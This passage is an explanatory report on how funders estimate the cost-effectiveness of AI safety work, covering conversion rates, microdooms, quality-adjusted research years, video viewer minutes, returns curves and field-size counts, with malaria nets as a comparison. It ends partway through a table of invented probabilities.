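# Converting intermediate goals into long-run value when estimating the benefit of AI safety work

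## What an estimate has to connect

People who work on AI safety hope to prevent harm on a very large scale. They train new researchers, press for laws and study how advanced AI systems go wrong. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work. A funder with a limited budget has to choose between, say, a fellowship for young researchers and a campaign for a bill. Some funders use a cost-effectiveness estimate, a calculation of how much good each dollar does, to help them choose.

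An estimate of the benefit of AI safety work has to connect intermediate goals to the long-run outcome. Intermediate goals are things a funder can count, such as trained researchers, published results and signed laws, which people want because they expect them to improve the long-run outcome. The long-run outcome is whether humanity survives the arrival of very capable AI, and how good its future is if it does. Nobody can observe that in time to learn whether last year's grants were any good, so an analyst has to assume how much a given amount of research improves safety. This kind of assumption is called a conversion rate. The quantity the estimate ends in, such as lives or the probability of a catastrophe, is its final measure.

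### The chain on one case

Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to a fellowship. The money pays for stipends and mentors. The fellowship produces 20 years of safety research that nobody would otherwise have done. The research makes a catastrophe a little less likely, and that small change in probability has a value, because a catastrophe would cost a great many lives. As a product, the chain is:

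*value per dollar = (units of the intermediate goal per dollar) × (change in risk per unit) × (value per unit of risk)*

The numbers in this example are all invented. An extra research year costs $100,000 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 in a million. A catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives, ignoring later generations. The $2 million pays for 20 research years, which lower the probability by 4 in a million and save 32,000 expected lives, at $62.50 per life.

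No health charity comes near that price. The estimate should still persuade nobody, because the 0.2 has no basis, and most of the difficulty in this subject is finding something better to replace it.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses a different split. It divides the good done per extra dollar into a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* expresses these as ratios: utility per percentage of the problem solved, percentage solved per percentage increase in resources, and percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves utility per extra dollar. Research years cancel in the same way in the fellowship case, but only if they refer to the same kind of research year throughout. If an analyst combines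 the price of a year of a beginner's time with a risk figure worked out for experienced scientists, the units still cancel but the result is meaningless. 80,000 Hours gives a similar warning about defining a problem one way when assessing its scale and another way when assessing its neglectedness.

Some projects would improve the future without changing the probability of catastrophe. For those, the analyst uses the change in the future's quality instead of the change in risk.

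### Risk, and the units for it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's possible value. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists outcomes that analysts regard as similarly bad to extinction although people live through them, such as a war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. The threshold for "most" is a choice. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets it at half. Under that definition, a regime that left humanity with 60% of the future's possible value would not count, though the loss would be vast.

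Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period, for example 3% over the next century. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, so a project that lowers the risk from 3% to 2.99% removes one basis point. A microdoom is a hundredth of a basis point, or one chance in a million, so removing one lowers the risk from 3% to 2.9999%. Both units measure absolute changes in risk. One basis point is a three-hundredth of a 3% risk but a three-thousandth of a 30% risk, so a claim of "a 1% reduction" is useless unless the reader knows what it is 1% of. The period also matters, because two analysts can agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next decade but disagree on how much it lowers the total risk if one expects the danger to be over by then and the other expects it to last for centuries.

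A project may fail, so estimates use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A bill that has a one-in-fifty chance of passing and would reduce risk by 10 basis points if it passed is worth 0.2 basis points in expectation. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. It concedes that this is an approximation for anyone who is risk-averse.

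The counterfactual effect of a project is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If 30 fellows go into safety research and 18 of them would have gone anyway, the effect is 12. The marginal effect is what the next unit of money or labour adds, as opposed to the average over all units so far. If the first 500 researchers reduce risk by 100 basis points and the next 500 reduce it by 30, the average is 0.13 basis points per researcher, but each researcher in the second group adds only 0.06. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* makes the same point, that 500 people seem to have far more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. The usual reason to expect this is that people take the best opportunities first. A funder deciding about the next dollar needs the marginal figure, but the average is often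 the only one anybody can estimate.

### What trials can measure

Malaria nets show what the chain looks like when there is evidence for it. In May 2026, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the charity evaluator approved its largest grant to date: $276 million for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, which works out at roughly $4,100 a death. (GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* has an average of $5,500 per life saved for its net funding in 2022–2024.)

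GiveWell credits the grant with only 46 million of the 92 million nets. It expects that without the grant, the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the same $115 million goes to delivery alone. The cost is therefore about $6 per additional net. Dividing by all 92 million nets would give $3 and make the grant seem twice as cost-effective as it is.

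The next link, from nets to deaths, has been tested in experiments. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 review of randomised trials, pooled five trials with 200,833 participants and found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%, saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 7.6). The trials date from 1987 to 2001, and mosquitoes have since grown more resistant to the insecticide, so GiveWell does not use the result unchanged.

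GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives the whole calculation for Uganda. A net costs $4.25 to distribute. People use 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each, and 17% of the population is under five, so it costs about $22 to get one more young child under a net. A million dollars therefore covers some 45,000 children for two years. Malaria kills 0.64% of unprotected children a year, directly or indirectly, and nets prevent 51% of those deaths. These rates imply that nets save 3.3 lives a year per 1,000 protected children, well below the 5.6 found in trials. The million dollars averts about 290 deaths, at $3,400 each. Further adjustments raise the cost per death averted to about $5,000. The largest reduction in the estimated benefit, 32%, accounts for other funders who would otherwise have paid for the nets. Even in this calculation, the last step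 relies on a judgement that no trial could have supplied, which is that averting a young child's death is worth 116 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year.

For the Congo grant, GiveWell also looked back at earlier campaigns. Its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a national survey showing that malaria infections had fallen about as much as the model predicted, and interviews in which households and community leaders confirmed the records of nets received.

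AI safety has no counterpart to either the trials or the survey, at least for the outcome that matters. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, and *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay for the charity analysts SoGive, points out that randomising it would require multiple worlds. Experiments on intermediate goals are more feasible. Someone could in principle randomise lobbying across times and places and count the laws that pass, though in practice there are too few cases. For a fellowship, an analyst could compare the applicants who just got in with those who just missed. This would give evidence about how many research years a dollar buys, but not about how much safer a research year makes people, unless research turns out to be a good surrogate, meaning an early measure that can stand in for an outcome that comes too late to observe.

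### How errors travel

The estimate multiplies the factors in the chain, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If the change in risk per research year is ten times too high, so is the value per dollar, even if the fellowship's accounts are perfect.

The Uganda figures follow this pattern almost exactly. GiveWell rates nets there at 15.5 times the value of giving people cash. That multiple drops to 8 if malaria mortality is 0.3% instead of 0.64%, and rises to 21 if it is 0.9%. For the Congo grant as a whole, the middle half of GiveWell's range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, about a fourfold spread.

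Now compare a simple model in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which takes the AI safety field as a whole and divides what it has cost by the risk it has removed. It has four inputs:

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the field so far | 0.01% to 2% | 200 |
| People in the field | 300 to 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 | 2.1 |
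| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years | 2.3 |

If the field has employed 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years, it has cost $1 billion. If that work has removed one percentage point of risk, each basis point cost $10 million. If it has removed only 0.01 percentage points, a basis point cost $1 billion. Using ranges for all four inputs, the essay estimates $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a factor of nearly 700. Better payroll data would barely narrow that range. Comparing it with the range for nets is a little unfair, since GiveWell's interval covers only the middle half of the possibilities. SoGive added a note questioning all four inputs, and three of its doubts, if correct, would lower the cost of reducing risk.

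The model also estimates the average benefit per dollar, but a funder wants to know the benefit of an additional dollar. The essay responds that a good training programme such as MATS, which selects and mentors new safety researchers, probably does at least as well per dollar as the field's average. That may be right, but it is a guess about selection.

A wrong sign at one step also carries through to the final estimate. The same essay takes seriously the possibility that safety work has mostly alerted reckless companies to how powerful AI could be. If so, getting more research years per dollar would increase the harm done per dollar.

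### Where to stop

An analyst does not have to go the whole way, and how far to go depends on what the funder is choosing between.

To compare two training programmes, it may be enough to estimate how much research each produces. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs and studies such programmes, commissioned models that measure output in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs, which are years of research weighted by factors such as the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it. On these models, a student programme called MLSS cost $330,000 and produced 6.4 QARYs, or 19 per million dollars. A safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, cost $110,000 and produced 360 QARYs, or about 3,300 per million dollars, which is about 170 times as many. That ratio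 doesn't depend on how much a QARY affects existential risk, because the same conversion rate would apply to both programmes and cancel out.

This avoids the step with the spread of 200. The Center also gives practical reasons: data can inform guesses about how many researchers a programme reaches and what they go on to study, and the people who run the programme find out sooner whether they were wrong. The inputs are still uncertain guesses, including a startling 360 research years from one workshop, and the ranking's reliability depends on them.

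The drawback is that this framework values only research. The Center says it puts no value on the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A funder who is weighing the fellowship against the bill therefore has to convert both into reductions in existential risk, which means assuming how much a research year lowers the risk and how much a law does. The funder can still leave out the size of the future, because two people who expect very different numbers of descendants can agree that lowering the risk by three basis points is better than lowering it by one. But this measure gives no value to a project that doesn't make catastrophe less likely, however much it would improve the future.

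Only someone comparing AI safety with a cause such as malaria nets needs to convert the estimate into lives or another measure of value, which requires deciding how much to value future people. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends estimating intermediate outputs and gives direct estimates of risk reduction a "maybe", because analysts who push the numbers far enough may stop believing them. The essay acknowledges that anyone with two different intermediate units still has to compare them, which again requires estimating risk or relative value. The Center for AI Safety suggests that funders in that position at least fix an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods and keep to it, so that their priorities are consistent from one grant to the next.

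## Choosing an intermediate goal that can be counted

A fellowship grant sets off a long sequence of events, and an analyst can count something at almost any point in it. Inputs, such as the years that researchers spend on safety, come near the start. Research years lead to outputs, such as papers. If an AI company uses a technique from one of those papers, that is an outcome. Enough outcomes may change the state of the world, for instance by making governments better able to control powerful AI.

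A research year is an input for a laboratory but an output for a training programme, so the labels depend on the point of view. Goals later in the sequence are harder to count, but estimating their long-run value takes less guesswork. Payroll records show how many research years a fellowship paid for, but not whether the work was useful. A technique used in a commercial system is much closer to what the funder wants, but few grants lead to one, and it is rarely clear how much credit each grant deserves.

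The far end of the sequence is viatopia, the term the philosopher William MacAskill uses in *Better Futures* (2025) for a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Near-best means at least 90% as good as the best future humanity could feasibly reach. His later essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), compares this to people lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher ground even before they know where to go. The essay gives a list, which MacAskill calls provisional, of things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures open and letting better arguments win out over time.

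An analyst couldn't score grants in units of viatopia, because the items on the list have no weights and can conflict. Faster AI progress, for example, might bring abundance sooner but also raise the risk of catastrophe. The definition also builds in the conversion to long-run value, because a society counts as a viatopia only if it is on track for a near-best future. An analyst would therefore need to know what leads to such a future before measuring how much closer a grant had brought society to viatopia. Analysts can still use the concept as a checklist, so that they credit a project that improves how society makes its largest decisions even if it doesn't change the risk of extinction.

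### Four tests

A good intermediate goal is measurable, which in practice means somebody other than the grantee can count it in time to affect the next grant. It is also comparable across projects. A funder can use the number of fellows to rank two fellowships, for example, but not to rank a fellowship against a prize.

The intermediate goal also needs a stable conversion rate, so that one more unit is worth about the same whichever project produces it. Papers are a poor unit because one paper may matter more than a thousand others, and researchers who know that a funder counts papers can split one into three. Lastly, the analyst should know whether more of the thing is better. More hours of video about AI aren't always better, because a video might tell its viewers to build the technology as fast as possible.

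The usual fix for an unstable conversion rate is to multiply a crude count by quality weights. These make the units more alike, but someone has to judge what each weight should be.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models count research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness, done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling an AI model.

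All other research counts for more or less than this. The Center gives a professor's hour ten times the weight of a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's hour a tenth. It counts research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Work with little bearing on safety gets zero. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) combines the weights over a 60-year horizon:

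*QARYs per participant = researcher type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt*

The Center adds this up over all participants, subtracts what they would have produced without the programme, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

A toy case from the same source shows how the calculation works. A course costs $200,000 and takes ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, in which case they would work from year 2 to year 60. The course would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Assuming no discounting and that everyone is always at their peak, the course produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. That is 11.6 QARYs for all ten students, or 58 per million dollars.

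The table below shows the Center's results for real programmes as it added the weights in stages. Figures are in QARYs per million dollars.

| Programme | Cost | Headcount only | Researcher type added | Ability and relevance added | Final, after productivity, leaving AI and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
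| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

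(The headcount column rests on different toy assumptions for students and for professionals, so it is only good for comparisons within each group.)

Atlas does badly mainly because of its price. The figures imply roughly 110 students at around $80,000 each. The Center had not been able to discuss its inputs with the organisers, and it counted none of the programme's aims outside technical safety research. MLSS was far cheaper per student, but the Center thought it had little effect on what students went on to study. The student group is a composite of several real ones, and its estimate is higher because it includes PhD students, who produce research soon.

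For comparison, the Center also estimated the effect of paying someone to do research. A very good scientist, funded for a year at $500,000 to work on trojans, yields 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. A PhD student funded for five years yields 8.7, or 35 per million. The scientist's single year counts as 84 research years because the Center assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, which makes 100 before small deductions for timing and productivity. The 360 QARYs from the NeurIPS workshop are also weighted units, so they don't represent 360 people each spending a year on research.

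### Why a social event comes first

The social cost about $15 per person. NeurIPS had already brought the researchers to one place, so the organisers paid for little beyond the event itself. The Center counted anyone who stayed longer than about five minutes as an attendee. Many were professors, which raised the weight of the average attendee to about 2.2 scientists.

The rest of the result comes from the Center's assumption that the event raised the relevance of the average attendee's research from about 0.21 to 0.26, on the scale where adversarial robustness is 1, and that much of this shift would persist through a career. For about 310 attendees, this gives roughly 310 × 2.2 × 0.05 × 60 years, or a little over 2,000 QARYs. Discounting and the other time adjustments reduce this to 150. Dividing by $5,200 gives 29,000 QARYs per million dollars.

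One reader who went through the code found this hard to believe. It comes to about half a QARY per attendee, or 1,000 hours of standard research for attending a party. The reader asked where the 25% rise in relevance came from, and pointed out that the code seemed to divide by 400 attendees, although the model's average attendance was about 312.

The Center generally estimated relevance by asking people who ran such programmes what they believed, then adjusting their replies to make them consistent. It conceded that this was a weak method for such an important number, and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. Such a study would need to be very sensitive, because the assumed changes can be small. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the Center assumed that the relevance of research by scientists, professors and PhD students would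 rise lastingly from 5.05 to 5.15.

The social costs so little that even if the true shift in relevance were a tenth of the assumed one, it would still yield 2,900 QARYs per million dollars, more than everything in the table except the workshop. But "per million dollars" is a misleading unit for an event that costs $5,200 and that organisers can hold perhaps once a year. A million dollars would pay for about 190 socials, and there aren't 190 conferences like NeurIPS. The Center says that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes, and that a low rank does not mean a programme has no place in a portfolio.

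Commenters on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* complain that readers cannot tell which inputs come from data, such as feedback surveys, and which are the Center's own opinions. The distinction matters more for the relevance of research topics than for wages, fixed costs and job prospects. When the Center varied the latter, results for the student programmes changed by less than a factor of about three, but switching between two plausible views about relevance could change them by a factor of a thousand.

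### Research now or research later

The Center treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD, is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a year done today. Matching one year of research today would therefore take about six years of research at that point.

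Someone might instead think that research gains 20% in value each year, which makes a research year eight years from now worth 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, present ones. These two people's estimates of the value of a student's future work relative to present work differ by a factor of about 26, even if they agree on everything else about the student.

The argument for 20% is that research fields often grow exponentially at first, and a newcomer can change the direction of a field of three people in a way that isn't possible in a field of 300. The Center guesses that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, had begun a year earlier, it would have had about 20% more researchers by 2023. It also considers 30% plausible, especially for anyone who expects very capable AI soon. At 30%, one year of research now is worth about 17 years of research done eight years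 from now.

The opposing view is that the best safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, so much of what people can do now won't apply later. The Center replies that today's language models already show some forms of deception, and that benchmarks and evaluations should carry over to later systems. That is a reasonable defence of doing research now, but it doesn't establish a particular rate. The growth argument also seems to imply a rate that falls as a field becomes more crowded, but the Center uses a constant one.

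At a constant 20%, an unbroken 60-year career starting today is worth about four and a half years of present research. This accounts for most of the roughly 14-fold drop for the three professional programmes in the table's last column. Students start later, so the drop is larger for their programmes, at about 20-fold for the student group, 50-fold for MLSS and the stipends, and 70-fold for Atlas.

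The professional programmes rank in the same order whatever the rate, because they all affect research that starts immediately. Their ranking against the student programmes does change, and at very low rates the undergraduate stipends rank first overall. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. A funder who uses these results to choose between students and professionals is therefore relying heavily on a view about when research matters most.

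### What the QARY leaves out

The Center chose not to convert QARYs into basis points of existential risk because doing so needs strong assumptions about how research improves safety. It agreed that the conversion would make programmes easier to compare.

Measuring benefit in QARYs gives policy work a score of zero. Even for research, the Center suggests that a funder judging a laboratory might prefer to count something closer to results, such as highly cited papers. Its models also omit interactions between programmes, so a student who needs both a course and a stipend to enter the field does not clearly belong in either row of the table.

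The relevance weights in the worked examples run from 0 to 100, where 0 means the research does nothing for safety. An analyst who thinks some research makes AI more dangerous would want to give that research a negative weight.

### Counting viewers

Videos offer a much better count to begin with, since YouTube records views. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, set out to rank channels for Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

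*quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment*

Audience is 1 for a random person in the world and usually falls between 0.1 and 100, though Abramovitch suggests it might reach a billion for an audience of only the US president. Fidelity measures how well a minute conveys an important message, compared with an average minute from Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message. The unit can therefore be negative, but the result depends on who is evaluating.

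They found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimate that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience.

Within days, the creators were disputing even the figures that were supposed to be easy to look up. Michaël Trazzi, whose TikTok clips had scored 18, recalculated the score as 389. He said the viewing time was off by a factor of ten and that his grant so far came to $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, and thought it should be $26,000, because he was counting weeks that Trazzi had worked unpaid. Combining Trazzi's viewing time with Abramovitch's cost gives a score of about 120.

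Miles reported that the estimate had left out his videos on another channel, Computerphile, and had put his funding at $1 million when he had received about $300,000. By his figures, he was at least 12 times as cost-effective as the ranking implied. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. Both disputes depend partly on whether to divide by a donor's money or by all the resources used, which analysts can decide before collecting any data.

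Other readers questioned whether viewer minutes were the right unit to count. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, even though the second option produces more viewer minutes. Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone acts on a video of a minute or less, and that the value of extra minutes falls off only slightly. Neither side had data on what viewers did after watching.

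Some such data exist. In May 2025 the channel Siliconversations published a video devoted to getting viewers to email their political representatives about AI, which led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations reached 1.4 million views but apparently produced far fewer emails. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers and magazines, estimates from surveys that on average 22% of readers lastingly change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Emails and changed minds are further along the sequence than minutes are, but a count of emails would miss a viewer who changes career three years later.

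There is also no agreed way to convert viewer minutes into other measures of value. Chen was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of a quality-adjusted minute. At 80,000 Hours, which makes the channel AI in Context, estimates of the value of an hour of viewing range from 1/3 to 1/300 of the value of an hour spent reading its website. A rate of 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar would match the Center's result for undergraduate stipends only if one QARY were worth about 590,000 of those minutes, and a funder can at least consider whether that figure seems too high or too low.

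### Estimates since 2025

These models have few public successors. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, a 2025 attempt to plan public evaluations of safety organisations, sorts them by theory of change, meaning how each expects its work to help. Its author had spent about 20 hours on the question and expected to write something quite different after 100. In April 2026, in a discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Chen said that Manifund was not preparing any more estimates after the one on YouTubers, though he would love to see more. An earlier contributor suggested that large funders have little reason to publish their own analyses, since they will get their money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism.

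*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that past training programmes had large and predictable effects on people who now work in AI safety. Its author works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on the team that funds much of this training. The evidence includes conversations with those people, who are well placed to say what influenced them. But these conversations cannot show how many others took the same courses and left the field, or how many of those who stayed would have entered it without them.

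Figures for the cost of one more unit are even rarer. According to a comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, $100,000 is four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort, which implies a marginal cost of $20,000 to $25,000 per place. By contrast, Mox advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 new video creators by citing a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar for AI safety videos. That figure comes from creators who already had channels, and beginners may do much worse.

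## Converting research into lower risk

A funder who has counted quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) still has to estimate how much each one reduces existential risk. Nobody has measured this, so analysts usually guess at something larger, such as how much risk the whole field removes, and work back to one researcher. Their results are easiest to compare in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe.

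### Doubling the field

An online tool from the Global Priorities Project, adapted from a method in Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), asks the user for only three guesses. The first is the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do. The second is the number of people who will be doing that work by the time such systems exist. The third is the share of the bad outcomes that doubling that number would avert.

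*reduction per career = total risk × share averted by doubling the field ÷ size of the field*

Suppose the total risk is 10%, the field will have 5,000 people, and doubling the field would avert a tenth of the bad outcomes. Doubling then removes one percentage point of risk, and each of the 5,000 extra people gets credit for 2 microdooms.

One early user complained that the tool had replaced one confusing quantity with two. Its creators agreed that the inputs were hard to estimate, but thought people had better intuitions about them than about the effect of a single career. They expected answers to be right to within a few orders of magnitude. They also suggested a minimum of about one in 10 billion, because fewer than 10 billion people are alive and someone whose estimate is far below that can probably find a better use for their share of influence over the future. This minimum rules out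 very little, since the estimate in the example above is 20,000 times higher.

Dividing by the size of the field gives each extra person equal credit, although the first probably does more good than the 5,000th. If each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, the first extra person removes about 1.44 (1/ln 2) times the average. This raises the estimate from 2 microdooms to 2.9, a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

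Timing is a bigger problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that, other things equal, early work is worth more than late work, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. The tool counts only the field's eventual size, not when each person joins. It also leaves out the chance that an early researcher steers the whole field, and that some research has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. Its creators guessed that the timing error was smaller than a factor of ten.

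A common variant counts the research years done so far instead of people, and assumes that each doubling of that total cuts the remaining risk by 5% to 10%. The range was first suggested in an online discussion in 2022, and a calculator published in 2026 still uses 5%. A field of 1,000 people that has done 10,000 research years would need another ten years to double that total if it didn't grow.

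### Returns curves

A returns curve shows how much risk the field would remove at each possible size. Its slope at the field's current size is the effect of one more career.

One early set of microdoom models, which their creator called extremely naive, includes a logarithmic curve. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points:

*risk removed by n people = 0.20 × ln n ÷ ln 100,000*

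The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time n doubles. It is zero for one person, so a field of one removes no risk, and a field of 100,000 removes the full 20 points. The slope of the curve is:

*risk removed by one more person = 0.20 ÷ (n × ln 100,000)*

The model uses a field size of 350 people. Since ln 100,000 is about 11.51, one more career lowers the risk by 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.51), or about 0.0000496. That is 49.6 microdooms, which the model rounds down to 49.

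Each doubling on this curve lowers risk by 1.2 percentage points, whether the field grows from one person to two or from 50,000 to 100,000. An analyst who estimates total risk at 25% and expects a 5% relative reduction per doubling gets almost the same figure, 1.25 points. The doubling method and the logarithmic curve are the same model, and their agreement adds no evidence because both depend on guesses about how much a doubling lowers risk.

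The same source also includes a linear estimate. If growing from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 newcomers removes about 10 microdooms. The logarithmic curve gives a lower average over that range, about 6 microdooms per newcomer. Its figure of 49 is higher because it applies only to the next person to join.

A third model gives 286 microdooms per person, but this is an average over people already in the field, not a marginal effect. It assumes that the existing 350 people have already removed 10 percentage points of risk, and 0.10 ÷ 350 is 286 in a million. It then divides the total among them using a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The median professional removes 31 microdooms and someone at the 90th percentile removes 269, still less than the mean. The mean is the right summary of that distribution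 for a funder who can't tell in advance who will be exceptional, but it doesn't estimate what an additional person would contribute. On the logarithmic curve, the first 350 people also remove about 10 points, or an average of 291 microdooms each, but the next person removes only 50.

If newcomers' contributions are as uneven as those of existing staff, a mean of 50 implies a median of about 5. A programme that adds only typical researchers would then deliver about a tenth of what the curve implies.

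### Recounting the field

The figure of 350 people is badly out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The same analyst had counted 400 in 2022. With 1,100 people, the formula gives about 16 microdooms per added career, a third of the original result.

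| Size of the field | Source of the figure | Microdooms per added career |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Original model | 50 |
| 600 | Technical staff only, 2025 | 29 |
| 1,100 | Technical and other staff, 2025 | 16 |
| 2,000 | Informal guess, 2026 | 9 |
| 10,000 | Including relevant research under other names | 2 |

The choice between 600 and 1,100 depends on what the 20 points represent. If they are the most that technical research could achieve, the count should exclude policy staff.

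The 2025 figure is rough. The analyst searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on relevant topics. Another commenter expected omissions to outweigh these overcounts, because many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation.

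The field is also growing, by 21% a year on the technical side, and training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If half of them stayed, the field would have more than 2,000 people and the next career would be worth about 8 microdooms. A headcount weights everyone equally, but organisations report a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors, so one more supervisor may be worth several more fellows.

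The field's growth offers a rough check on the rest of the formula, which changing n doesn't test. On this curve, growing from 350 people to 1,100 removed two percentage points of existential risk. Anyone who finds that hard to believe can lower the 20 points, which reduces the result per career in proportion.

These figures are also per career, and funders often pay for research by the year. Sixteen microdooms per career is about 3 per research year if dangerous AI arrives in five years, or 0.4 per research year over a 40-year career. The invented fellowship example at the start of this report assumed 0.2.

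### Crediting the field and dividing

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimates that all AI safety work so far has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of existential risk. Dividing that reduction by the person-years of work behind it, instead of by its cost, gives the value of a research year. In the earlier example, where 2,000 people removed one percentage point in five years, a research year is worth 1 microdoom.

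He prefers this to tracing the effect of one researcher's work forward because the effect of the whole community is large enough for him to grasp. For an individual, he would have to multiply the chance that their research agenda is conceptually right by the chance that it makes the difference between catastrophe and safety. The result would be too small for him to judge intuitively.

People's sense of what a whole field has achieved may also be unreliable. Sempere reached his upper limit by elimination. He was sure that the field had removed less than 50, 20, 10 or even 5 percentage points of risk, and settled on 2. His labour figures are better supported. He started with a 2022 organisation-by-organisation count by 80,000 Hours, which found the equivalent of 100 to 800 full-time staff. He then raised the upper limit to 10,000 people to allow for growth since 2022 and for relevant research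 that isn't labelled as safety work.

His upper limit of 2 percentage points contradicts the Pareto model, which assumes that 350 people lowered the risk by 10 points. With a 2-point reduction, their average contribution drops from 286 microdooms to 57, and at his lower limit it drops to 0.3. There is little evidence for either figure. An analyst choosing between them has to ask what the field has done that could have lowered the probability of catastrophe by ten points, or even by two. Sempere puts total existential risk over roughly the next century at 7% to 30%, so even two points would be a substantial share of the total.

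Sempere's method also produces an average effect. On the logarithmic curve, the average exceeds the marginal effect by a factor of ln n, which is about 7 for a field of 1,100. A funder who accepts both the curve and the average of 1 microdoom per research year should therefore credit an additional research year with about 0.14 microdooms. Sempere models only the good that the field has done, so the figure leaves out research that makes AI more dangerous.

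### Following one project forward

The alternative that Sempere avoids is to write down everything that has to go right. Take a project that needs 20 research years and would lower existential risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, if it fully succeeded. The probabilities here are invented:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| The agenda is sound | 20% |
| The team finishes before dangerous AI arrives | 30% |
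| AI developers adopt the result | 40% |
| Nobody else would have produced it in time | 25% |

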